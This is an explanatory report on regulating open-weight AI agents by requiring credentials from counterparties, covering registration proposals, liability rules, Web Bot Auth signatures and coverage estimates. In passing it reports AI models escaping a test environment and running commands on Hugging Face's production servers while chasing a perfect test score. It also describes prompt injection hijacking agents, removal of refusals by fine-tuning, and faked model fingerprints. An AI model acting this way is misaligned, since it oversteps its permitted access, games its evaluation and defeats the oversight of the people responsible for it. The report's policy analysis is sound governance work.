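# Enforcement through counterparties as a response to open-weight agents

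## Open-weight agents and why their developers cannot recall them

An AI agent is a program that uses tools and online services to carry out tasks, such as answering email or buying goods, with an AI model choosing each step. The model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on suitable hardware, and an agent that relies on such a model is an open-weight agent. The person or organisation that sets an agent running is its operator. An operator who runs an open-weight agent on their own hardware needs nothing further from the company that developed the model, and the company cannot watch the agent or switch it off.

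Enforcement through counterparties is a proposal to govern open-weight agents from outside. A counterparty is a person or business that knowingly deals with an agent, for example by selling to it, hosting it or moving its money. A counterparty that can stop an activity by refusing its service is a gatekeeper. Before serving an agent, counterparties would demand a credential, which is a verifiable statement about the agent, such as who answers for its conduct. An issuer checks the facts behind a credential and vouches for them. Much of the interest in the proposal comes from worry about "untethered" agents, soniafpearson's term in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* for agents whose actions nobody can in practice trace to a legally accountable person or organisation.

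### Weights, and what turns a model into an agent

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus some code that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly to make the model better at predicting text, and the final values contain whatever the model has learned. To use the model, a program converts text into numbers, runs them through the weights and converts the result back into text. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can do this without contacting the developer.

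The file can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the autumn of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is far too large for an ordinary laptop, though many open-weight models are much smaller.

An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open-source" one. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can study or reproduce the model. Lambert contrasts both with models such as Claude and GPT, which their developers offer only through an API (application programming interface), a way for one program to send requests to another. Most of what people loosely call open-source AI is only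 open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. The distinction hardly matters for recall, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

A model by itself only turns text into text. A programmer makes it an agent by putting it inside a loop; soniafpearson describes an agent as a "while loop" that calls a language model. The program sends the model the task description, a list of available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model returns text that names a tool and its input, such as a web address to open or a command to run. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or somebody stops the program.

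An agent's parts are interchangeable. One script can call several models, and many scripts can call the same model, each with its own instructions and stored memories. The script may also run on a laptop while the model it calls runs in a data centre on another continent. It therefore matters which part a company controls.

### Three ways of running an agent

In the most familiar arrangement, the model runs at a deployer, a company that operates AI systems as a service for others and can see their inputs and outputs. The deployer can keep logs, run automatic filters over requests, close a customer's account and withdraw the model altogether. Besides the text, it can see account creation, payment signals, the use of proxies (relays that disguise where a request comes from) and patterns in the queries, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), an opinion piece that favours policing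 access to models over restricting the models themselves.

These controls work, but imperfectly. Stout recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could count the accounts and exchanges because all the traffic had passed through its own machines, but it had still served every exchange. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was running in-house broke out of a test environment during an internal security evaluation and ran commands on the production servers of Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. It was at least clear whose models they were and who was running them, and Hugging Face would have had an obvious company to sue, as soniafpearson remarks.

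Once a model's weights are public, any company with the hardware can deploy it and sell access, not just the developer. Each company has these same controls over its own customers, but a customer who loses an account at one can try another.

An operator can also rent a machine from a cloud host, copy the weights onto it and run the model there without the developer's involvement. The host knows who pays and which machines they use, and it can cut those machines off. It does not ordinarily read the text that passes through the model, because the operator's own software processes it. Any logs of the agent's requests and replies belong to the operator.

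When an agent runs on its operator's own hardware, there is also no outside host that can intervene. A careful operator can still log everything the agent does, set limits on it and shut it down. But only the operator has these controls, so they don't help if the operator is careless or malicious, or has died and left the machine on.

| | Through a deployer | On a rented machine | On the operator's own hardware |
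|---|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor inputs and outputs | The deployer | The operator; not ordinarily the host | The operator |
| Who has logs | The deployer | The operator; the host has billing and usage records | The operator, if anyone |
| Who can ban the account | The deployer | The host | Nobody, as there is no account |
| Who can shut the model down | The deployer | The host or the operator | The operator |
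| Who can alter the weights | Whoever runs the service | The operator | The operator |

### What changes on the day of release

A developer loses control of a model when it releases the weights, as Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Moonshot offered the model first as a service and then as a download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 23 October 2026 that the model was available through the company's own apps and API, and promised the full weights by 4 November. The programmer Simon Willison tried the model through the API that day. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output. During those twelve days, Moonshot could have revised the model, closed any customer's account or withdrawn the model entirely.

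Moonshot then published the weights on Hugging Face. It still has all those powers over its own service, but none over a copy that someone else runs. Deleting the file from its Hugging Face page would end downloads from that page, but people could still use and share the copies they had already made. Weights cost almost nothing to duplicate, as Stout points out, and copies of the popular models are already all over the world. If a flaw comes to light later, Moonshot can only publish a corrected version and hope that operators switch.

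Governments have little more control over a published model file than its developer does. The United States can put a foreign developer on its Entity List, which restricts exports to that company. But Stout notes that a listing would not stop an American from downloading a model that is already public, and that US export rules generally do not cover freely published software.

A developer's last chance to shape an open-weight model therefore comes before release. Moonshot, for example, cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

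Every copy of the model includes a change of this kind, but the people who hold the copies can undo it. An operator can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to restore missing skills or remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Operators can also merge two models from different developers into one. soniafpearson raises both practices as a legal difficulty, because identifying the original developer may not identify the party responsible for the model's behaviour. The results of the developer's safety tests on the original also may not apply to the altered copy.

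### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the best-known agent software that people run themselves. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in 2025, and a US non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, became its steward in 2026. Steinberger now works at OpenAI, a major donor to the foundation, but still makes OpenClaw's technical decisions. The code is free under a permissive licence. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

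A user installs OpenClaw on a computer, gives it access to accounts and files, and sends it instructions through a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Add-ons called skills provide its abilities. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes dozens of skills that come with the installation, for jobs from sending email and calendar invitations to controlling the lights at home, and a public directory with hundreds more from other users. OpenClaw also keeps a memory between conversations. Foroudian's *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform* lists among its features the ability to run code and start scheduled tasks without a new instruction, so it can work while its operator is asleep.

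The publicity about OpenClaw doesn't reliably show how many people use it. Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, writes of "millions" but gives no source. The OpenClaw Foundation reports 4.5 million "new claws" a week but doesn't define a claw. A claw seems most likely to mean a download. The Information reported more than 400,000 downloads on one Tuesday, near a daily record of 500,000. At 500,000 a day, weekly downloads would total 3.5 million, the same order of magnitude as the Foundation's figure.

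OpenClaw may well have millions of users, but the download figures in The Information's report do not establish this. The figures come from npm, a service that distributes software packages, and Amplifying's *npm downloads* warns that a single automated testing system can fetch the same package thousands of times. Daily installs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from about one million to between 13 and 46 million for a week in May 2026, then immediately fell back.

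OpenClaw supplies the agent loop and the operator chooses the model, so OpenClaw's popularity does not measure the number of open-weight agents. The installer in version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, looks for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a model already stored on the machine, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's report *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026). With a Claude subscription, OpenClaw is open agent software driving a closed model. Anthropic sees every request the agent sends to the model and can refuse to answer, but it cannot delete the program or stop the operator from switching to another model. With a local open-weight model, the same program is a locally run open-weight agent, and no deployer sees its requests.

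The chip maker NVIDIA has made that second setup easy. Its version, NemoClaw, installs OpenClaw and NVIDIA's own open models on the owner's hardware with one command. Microsoft has instead built OpenClaw's code into Scout, a line of agents for businesses with Microsoft's security controls.

The OpenClaw project cannot easily measure what share of its users run local models. Installations check for updates daily through its telemetry service, but they send optional statistics, including which families of model provider are in use, only if the operator turns them on. People who run a model at home for privacy are presumably less likely to do so.

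### How capable open-weight models are

All this would matter less if the models that people can download were weak, but by late 2026 they trail the best closed models by only months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the weights became public.

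Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before the Kimi weights came out, and 93 days before 3 December, when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. Earlier flagships fall in the same range: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case open-weight models are further behind the true frontier.

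Other measures give somewhat different estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at four months on its own index for the first part of 2026. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This measure is more relevant to agents. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours and that open models could do so about four months later. Both kinds could handle tasks under eight hours.

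On some tests the gap nearly disappears. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents on realistic command-line tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison noted that at the October launch, K3.1 Pro ranked above every closed model except Opus 5.5 on another Artificial Analysis index, and that no model with weights due for release had come so close to the top before.

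## The argument for enforcement through counterparties

An agent running on its owner's hardware still has to deal with outside businesses to do most things that matter, such as buying goods, moving money, opening accounts or renting extra computing power. Each of those businesses can refuse. Authorities may have no way to reach the agent, but they can usually find the payment company it uses.

The people who developed enforcement through counterparties between 2024 and 2026 wanted different rules. Some wanted services to be free to ask for identification. Others considered making businesses pay for the harm an unidentified agent does after they serve it.

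### From identifiers to registration

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, wanted governments and the public to know more about who uses agents, where, how and why. They assessed three tools: identifiers that travel with an agent's requests, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Most of their analysis assumes that a deployer runs the agent and can attach the identifier. They expected deployers to run a substantial share of agents, partly because the most capable models were then available only through deployers. That reason is weaker now that downloadable models trail the most capable ones by months, so the paper's shorter discussion of agents without a deployer matters more.

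For those agents, they proposed using the providers of tools and services as "distributed enforcement mechanisms". A bank, for example, could turn away any agent that lacked an identifier from a deployer it trusted. The identifier might be just an extra line in a request header. It could also lead to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's user, its permissions and the results of safety tests on the underlying model.

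Chan and colleagues recognized that an agent can get around this by ignoring the interface a service offers to programs and using the ordinary website as a person would. They suggested better detection, or proof of human identity for high-risk actions. They also noted that many users would stay with the official interfaces because those are easier. That is probably true of ordinary users, but someone with a reason to hide won't stick with them for convenience.

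They also worried that if the scheme worked, and useful services accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would feel strong pressure to use those companies, however much the companies logged. So they preferred to explore voluntary standards first, along with free identifiers for people who run their own agents. Their model was Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites. They also thought the requirement might cover only risky services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens.

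*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a follow-up from some of the same researchers, made a still milder proposal, under which agents without an ID would keep their access to services, perhaps at a limited rate. Unlike a refusal, a rate limit hardly affects an agent that needs to make only one fraudulent payment, though it hampers one that needs ten thousand accounts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treated IDs as one part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agent, which would also govern how agents interact with one another and help remedy the harm they do.

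Legal scholars have proposed registering agents. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that law must supply the machinery for making and applying rules as well as the rules themselves, and gives registration and identification regimes for autonomous agents as one of three examples. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a tiered proposal by Werbach that borrows from corporate law. Its basic tier gives each agent a unique identifier that makes it visible to the legal system. *Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes its own scheme, in which registration ties an agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority. Where there is a continuing contract, each counterparty also signs.

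None of this is in place for agents. The European Union requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register. The register records that a system exists and who provides it, but a shop could not use it to find out whose copy of a program had just placed an order. AI Frontiers, a newsletter that surveyed the proposals, concluded that the infrastructure to identify and track today's agents is still missing.

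### The agent as a stateless ship

In an abstract that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, connected registration to refusal. She begins by claiming that the law has granted legal personality to nonhuman things for two thousand years, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may act with no such person behind it.

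Rajagopalan sorts agents into three groups: those that one firm both builds and deploys, those with separate but known developers and deployers, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. The paper then tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on each group. All five fail for the third group, at different points but for the same reason: there is nobody to hold responsible. Making the agent a legal person would not help much. A claimant could name the agent in a lawsuit, but would have no representative to summon, no assets to collect and no way to stop the agent.

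Rajagopalan's alternative draws on the rules for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life, and suspension. Identification matters most to counterparties. The agent would present its registered identifier to every site it visits and every business it deals with whenever it acts, so that a court could later trace the act to whoever is behind the agent. An unregistered agent would be a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful, and every compliant provider may refuse it".

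A ship ordinarily sails under the flag of the country that registers it. Nobody can make a stateless ship take a flag, but ports can make it hard for the ship to operate without one, though how reliably they do so is a separate question. Refusing service to agents is fairly similar. Maritime law also allows courts to arrest a ship and sell it, so that victims recover money even when the owner is bankrupt or unknown. This remedy fits agents less well, because a ship is a single expensive object that has to come into port somewhere, while a copy of a downloadable model has almost no resale value and its operator can start another in minutes.

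Rajagopalan's comparison reached a wider audience through *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay by Sonia Farrell Pearson (soniafpearson) of Harvard and the economist Tyler Cowen. Banks behave more cautiously when they must hold capital that they stand to lose, and Cowen and Pearson ask whether agents would too. This requires an agent that persists over time, values money, and is within reach of a legal system that can take the money away. A court cannot fine something it cannot identify, so the agent has to register and show a credential. An untethered agent may prefer not to, so others have to refuse to deal with it until it does. The counterparty rule is thus one supporting step in an argument about capital, which Cowen and Pearson describe as an exploratory test, not a recommendation.

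The proposal would start with computing power, because no agent runs without it. It would then make counterparties of every kind liable for dealing with unregistered agents.

Writers disagree about what a credential should establish. Rajagopalan insists that a human, or an entity that humans own, must answer for the agent. Arbel (2026), writing with Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, also assumes a human owner, proposing an "A-corp", a company that AIs run and people own. An untethered agent by definition has no such person, so it could never qualify under either scheme. Cowen and Pearson are willing to consider an agent that posts money instead. They note the awkward consequence that such an agent must have earned or borrowed the money before it registered, which means somebody dealt with it while it had no credential.

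Most people who run agents at home do not have this problem. An ordinary OpenClaw user could put their name on a form. The rule requires such users to identify themselves, and their agents become untethered only if they decline, disappear or lie.

### Voluntary refusal, a duty to check, and liability

The proposals contain three different rules, which differ in who decides to refuse and what happens to a business that doesn't.

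Voluntary refusal leaves the choice to each business. In the sentence about stateless ships, Rajagopalan writes that providers "may" refuse. That permission helps a business that might otherwise fear a complaint for turning customers away, but it changes nothing for a business that wants the sale. Email is an encouraging precedent. Broughel, an economist who replied to Cowen and Pearson the same month, points out that email has no natural place to collect a tax on spam, because it runs on an open protocol and much of the spam comes from hijacked machines. Private filtering brought spam under control once a handful of companies handled most people's inboxes. But those companies' own customers were complaining about spam, whereas a shop that sells to an unidentified agent may have no unhappy customer.

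A legal duty would take away businesses' choice about whether to check. A statute would name the businesses it covers and require them to ask for a credential, and a regulator could penalise a business that failed to ask even if no harm followed. Banks already have a similar duty under "know your customer" rules, which require them to establish who owns an account. Deciding how much checking is enough would be hard. A business that accepts a stolen credential after a reasonable check has presumably done its duty, even though the check failed to stop the agent.

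Chan and colleagues discussed compulsory refusal and offered a gentler alternative, in which courts would consider an operator's use of identifiers when deciding what that operator owes. This gives careful operators a reason to adopt identifiers, but it works only if someone can find the operator.

Liability is the most severe of the three rules. In Cowen and Pearson's version, a person, a company or a registered agent that transacted with an unregistered agent might be liable for what that agent did. The victims bring the cases, so no inspector is needed. The sum owed depends on the harm rather than the size of the sale. In an invented example, a host that earned $20 from renting a server to an unregistered agent could owe $200,000 for the fraud the agent committed with it. Cowen and Pearson think a high enough cost would deter most parties.

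The effect of liability depends largely on whether a business has to have known that its customer was an unregistered agent. If it is liable only when it knew or should have known, the courts will have to decide what counts as a proper check, and liability will work much like a duty to check. If it is liable regardless, it can be sued over agents it had no way of spotting, and its safest course is to demand identification from every customer, human or not. Under either rule, the threat of a lawsuit makes a business more willing to refuse an agent it has recognised, but doesn't help it recognise an agent that poses as a person.

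### The five premises

Whichever rule a government picks, the argument that it would control open-weight agents rests on five claims:

1. A locally run agent can obtain a credential that means something.
2. Services can recognise an agent that lacks one.
3. Services will turn that agent away.
4. An agent that meets a refusal will find few substitutes.
5. The harms of concern pass through dealings of this kind.

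The scheme needs a credential issuer that accepts people who run agents at home and still verifies something about them. If law-abiding home users have no way to get a credential, the requirement amounts to a ban on running one's own agent, and the lack of a credential is no evidence that an agent is dangerous. Credentials are also uninformative if anyone can get one without an identity check.

An agent without credentials is hard to recognize because people don't carry them either. A website visitor who shows none may be an agent that should have them or a person who doesn't need them. Cowen and Pearson regard this as a general weakness of any law that treats agents and humans differently, because the two can act for each other. For example, an agent might impersonate a person or pay one to act on its behalf.

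The claim about refusal is a matter of incentives, since each refusal costs a sale and every check costs something to run.

Besides going to a rival company, an agent that a bank has refused might use cryptocurrency or pay somebody to open an account in their own name. Cowen and Pearson find the second case unpromising for the agent's victims. The victims could sue the account holder, but that person probably has little money and could hardly recover anything from the agent.

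The final claim is that a rule about dealings affects a break-in only if the agent needs to buy or rent something to carry it out, because the target of a break-in is not a counterparty.

### What the premises imply about coverage

Coverage is the share of the activity of concern that the requirement stops or makes traceable. Nobody has measured it, so the numbers here are invented, only to show how the claims combine.

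Take 1,000 harmful episodes involving agents without credentials, and suppose that each episode depends on at most one dealing with a counterparty. Say that 60% of them involve such a dealing, which leaves 600. Services recognise the agent in 70% of those, or 420. They turn it away in half of the cases where they recognise it, or 210, and in half of those the agent finds no substitute. That makes 105 episodes out of 1,000:

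0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.105

So coverage is about 10%, although none of the four assumptions looks especially pessimistic. Each percentage applies only to the cases that survived the one before, so even if each were 90%, coverage would be 66%. If strict liability persuaded every business to refuse every agent it recognised, coverage would still only double to 21%. The remaining losses would come from agents that nobody recognised, agents that went elsewhere, and harms that involved no dealing with a business.

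A supporter of the proposal can reasonably reply that few projects of any size involve only one dealing. An agent running a scam may need a domain name, a server, an email account, a phone number and several payments, and it has to get past every provider. Suppose a task takes ten dealings, each with a 20% chance of stopping the agent for good. The agent gets through all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so one of them stops it about 89% of the time.

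The two calculations are closer than they look. In the first, the chance that a single dealing stops an agent is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 17.5%, which is close to 20%. With ten independent dealings at 17.5% each, the chance of a stop rises to 85%. Since only 60% of the harm involves dealings, coverage is 51%. The same pessimistic inputs therefore give coverage of roughly a tenth with one dealing and roughly a half with ten.

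But the chances have to be independent, and there are several reasons to doubt that they would be. The table keeps the 20% figure and changes how the ten dealings are assumed to be related.

| What the 20% means | Chance that ten dealings stop the agent |
|---|---|
| Each dealing has its own independent 20% chance of stopping the agent | 89% |
| One agent in five is recognisable everywhere, and the others nowhere | 20% |
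| Each provider has an independent 20% chance of refusing, and the agent may try three providers for each of its ten needs | 8% |
| One provider in five checks, and the operator knows which ones and avoids them | 0% |

An agent that passes for a human customer at one shop will probably pass at another, because it uses the same disguise at both. This is particularly likely if both shops buy their detection software from the same company. Ten such checks therefore give much less protection than ten independent ones would.

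A bigger problem is that operators can choose their providers. The 89% figure is based on an operator who picks providers at random and gives up at the first refusal, but a real operator can ask around. Once one person finds a host that doesn't check credentials, they can post its name on a forum, and others can go straight to it. The checks then miss the people they were meant for, even though the same share of providers still checks. This may happen even without a determined operator, because an agent that is refused may try the next provider by itself. According to Cowen and Pearson, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a perfect score on a test.

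An operator cannot avoid checks by switching providers if every provider of a service checks credentials. Suppose this is true of one of the ten needs, and that its providers recognise and refuse 90% of agents without credentials. If retrying does not help, that service alone stops nine in ten of these agents, however lax the providers of other services are. The proposal can therefore achieve high coverage only if there is a service that harmful projects need and nearly all of its providers will check credentials.

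### Which agents the rule would catch

Cowen and Pearson write that their scheme catches the agent that was "mostly law-abiding to begin with". They do not claim that it would stop a determined operator. Agents can still operate outside the system by using private hardware, stolen credentials or providers that ignore the rules, and those with a reason to do so will probably find a way.

Broughel accepts the point and does not think it sinks the proposal. The costs of any regulation fall on the people who comply with it. Banks must identify their customers, yet false identities get through, and so do shell companies with no assets and no real person behind them. Nobody proposes to abolish the banking rules for that reason. A regime, in Broughel's view, should be judged on whether it improves behaviour at the margin, and the trouble with agents is an old one that AI might make much bigger.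 (Broughel also defends the use of intermediaries in general, provided that the law does it openly and does not use them to squeeze lawful but unpopular businesses.)

The comparison with banking shows that governments will keep a rule that people often evade, but not that the rule works well. Cowen and Pearson cite a 2011 United Nations estimate that the authorities seize less than 1% of laundered criminal proceeds. Seizures aren't the only purpose of the banking rules, which may also deter people and leave records for investigators, but the figure is a reason not to assume that a familiar kind of rule is effective.

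Well-meaning operators also cause harm. Cowen and Pearson give the example of an agent that accidentally drains somebody's bank account while pursuing a good cause. If that agent had a credential, the victim would know whom to ask for the money back. Enforcement that reaches law-abiding operators is therefore useful, and more so the larger their share of the damage.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that carelessness causes 800 of the 1,000 harmful episodes and malice causes 200, and that the requirement covers 60% of the careless cases and 5% of the malicious ones. It then covers 490 episodes, or 49%. But if a malicious episode does ten times as much damage as a careless one, the requirement covers only 21% of the damage. Cowen and Pearson remark that a very small minority of agents could wreak havoc, which is a reason to care about the share of damage covered, although they have careless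 actors in mind as well as bad ones.

The proportions could also get worse over time. Cowen and Pearson argue that if shutting agents down works only some of the time, the agents best able to evade it survive and copy themselves, much as resistant bacteria can survive an antibiotic. Refusals might have a similar effect, because operators would copy whichever setup counterparties still served.

Broughel's defence is limited because an indirect requirement works only on agents that depend enough on lawful businesses to be hindered when those businesses refuse them. Broughel thinks this may well describe most agents most of the time, but regards it as an open question whether fully untethered agents will become common. If they did, such policies would mostly fail to reach them.

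## What a credential proves and how a locally run agent could get one

The argument's first premise is that people who run agents at home can get a meaningful credential. The nearest thing in use today is a digital signature on an agent's web requests, under a protocol called Web Bot Auth. A home user can produce such a signature for almost nothing, but it is less clear what a shop or hotel can conclude from it.

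### One signed request

A digital signature depends on two matching keys, which are long numbers. The private key makes signatures and stays secret, while anyone who has the public key can check them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, apply this to bots and agents. Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company whose network sits in front of many websites, and Major works at Google. They build on RFC 9421, a 2024 specification for signing parts of a web request. A signed request goes like this:

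1. The operator's software generates the pair of keys.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory, at a web address the operator controls.
3. For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text and signs it with the private key. The text includes the name of the site, the address of the key directory, a fingerprint of the key, and the times when the signature starts and stops being valid. The request carries the signature, a list of what it covers and the directory's address in three extra headers.
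4. The site fetches the directory, picks out the key that matches the fingerprint and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory, so it need not fetch it again for every request.
5. The site looks up the directory's address in its own list of signers, and serves the agent, slows it down or refuses it.

A site can also refuse an unsigned request and invite the agent to sign. Each site decides for itself which signers to trust, because the protocol has no list of good signers and no way for sites to share their assessments of an agent.

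A small site is unlikely to research every signer, so it may prefer a list that somebody else maintains. Cloudflare opened one in late summer 2025. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, whoever runs an agent service fills in a form and agrees to Cloudflare's policy, and Cloudflare then checks the signatures for the websites that use its network. The first four entries were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

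For agents on this list, the signature generally comes from the platform that supplies the browser, not from the person who gave the instructions. Goose fits this pattern less easily because Block designed it to run on the user's own machine. Lee does not explain who holds Goose's signing key, and each option has a drawback. If every download contained the same private key, any user could extract it and sign other software's requests as Goose. If Block kept the key on a server, Goose would need Block's help to sign anything. If each user had a separate key, a signature would no longer show that the software was Goose.

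### An unfinished standard

Companies are already using Web Bot Auth, though its specifications are unfinished. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, planned to send the main specifications for final review in April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. But Meunier and Major's text became a working group document only on 1 September 2026, as version 00, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

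Members have also disagreed about what the protocol is for. At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025, several participants asked the proposers to define the problem, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Eric Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy automated traffic without ending anonymous browsing. The chairs concluded that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter. Rescorla has since co-written an alternative that preserves anonymity, and the IETF (2026) agenda for the group's July meeting gave the two designs forty minutes each.

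The charter limits how far the finished standard could help with enforcement. It covers websites meant for people, not the interfaces that programs use to deal directly with a cloud host or a payment company, though those usually require an account anyway. It also excludes authenticating an agent's end user and techniques for distinguishing non-participating bots from ordinary visitors.

### What the signature proves

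A hotel that receives a signed booking might want to know four things:

- the same key signed earlier requests;
- a named person answers for the agent;
- that person authorised this booking;
- a particular model is running, with particular safeguards.

The signature alone proves only that the signer holds the key, which lets the hotel recognise a returning signer. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether the request is authorised. An operator with a bad record can abandon one directory address and set up another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

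Even a valid signature may not tie the key to a particular booking. The minimum signature covers the name of the site and the directory's address, but not the page, the type of request or anything the agent typed into a form. An intermediary that sees one signed request could therefore attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. An operator can extend the signature to cover the page and the contents of the form, which would be sensible for a purchase, but the protocol doesn't require it.

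A credential can name a responsible person only if its issuer has checked who that person is. Web Bot Auth has no such issuer, and the August 2026 version of Meunier and Major's text prohibited tying a signing key to a specific individual. The September version drops the prohibition but still warns that such a key exposes personal information and makes the individual easy to track. If the law required someone to answer for each agent, it would be safer to keep that person's name in an issuer's private records than to tie it to the key.

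Knowing who the operator is doesn't show what they agreed to. The agent's software signs whatever the agent sends, including requests the operator never wanted. A malicious web page can contain hidden text that an agent mistakes for instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and the hijacked agent would keep producing valid signatures. Evidence of authorisation would have to come from the operator, perhaps as a signed statement that the agent may make one hotel booking for up to €300 this week. Payment companies are developing signed mandates of roughly this kind. If the agent runs on a home computer, the key that signs the statement must be kept where the agent can't use it, such as on the operator's phone, because otherwise the agent could sign its own permission.

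The claim about the model is the hardest to prove. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that must hold before a recipient can trust an agent's ID: the ID must arrive unaltered, it must come from the author it names, it must belong to the agent that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. Ordinary cryptography can show whether the ID was altered and who wrote it. Linking the ID to the right agent is a separate problem, because someone could obtain an ID for one agent and use it with another.

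A deployer can help with this because it runs the model and can attach the ID to the output. The details may still be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing its safety tests. But a site can ask the deployer, which knows what it is running.

Only the operator of a locally run agent knows which model it is running. Suppose the agent's software computes a fingerprint of the model file and reports it to the hotel. An operator who controls the machine can change the software to report the original model's fingerprint while running a version with the refusals removed. Some processors can sign a report of the software they have loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, which would make this kind of lie harder. But few home machines can do this for the graphics chips that usually run the model, and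 an operator with physical access to the hardware can tamper with it. The report would also have to cover the agent's instructions, tools and memory, because an unmodified model can still do harm if someone tells it to.

### Two routes for an agent at home

An operator with a website can already publish a key and start signing. Many people who run agents at home have no website. For them, Chan and colleagues suggested a free, automatic service like the one Let's Encrypt runs for websites. It could plug into the software people use to run agents, so that a user could request and attach an ID without understanding the cryptography. They left the practical details for later.

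Let's Encrypt can issue certificates automatically because a computer can test whether an applicant controls a website. It asks the applicant to make a small change that only someone in control of the site could make, then checks that the change is there. It does not need to know who the applicant is. A home agent may have no website to test, but its software can prove that it holds a private key.

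In *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, Singh (2026) proposes that a host publish key directories for many small operators. Singh has built software for this at Airlock Protocol. To enrol, an operator's software signs a random number the host has just sent, which shows that it has the private key without revealing it. The host then publishes the public key, ideally at a separate address for each operator. The operator keeps the private key and can take the same identity to a new machine, internet provider or model.

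The separate addresses matter because some sites treat all the keys in a directory as belonging to a single agent. Singh reports that at least one widely used checking programme does this. If a thousand hobbyists shared a directory, one spammer among them could get them all blocked. Singh's draft is an individual contribution to the IETF, and the working group has not adopted it.

A registry of people offers a different route. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop held that August with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. An agent registers with a third party and names its principal, the legal person it acts for. It receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which, like a number plate, means little to most people who see it but lets the registry look up the principal. "Pairwise" ordinarily means that the agent has a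 different identifier for each counterparty, so that a hotel and a bookshop cannot find out that they share a customer by comparing records.

The registry can also keep a profile of the agent, listing its model, the tests that model has been through, the agent's principal and the scope of the agent's authority. A counterparty may ignore all this, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular items. It would presumably ask for more before a large transfer than before a small purchase. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive records and disclose them only through legal process after the agent has done harm.

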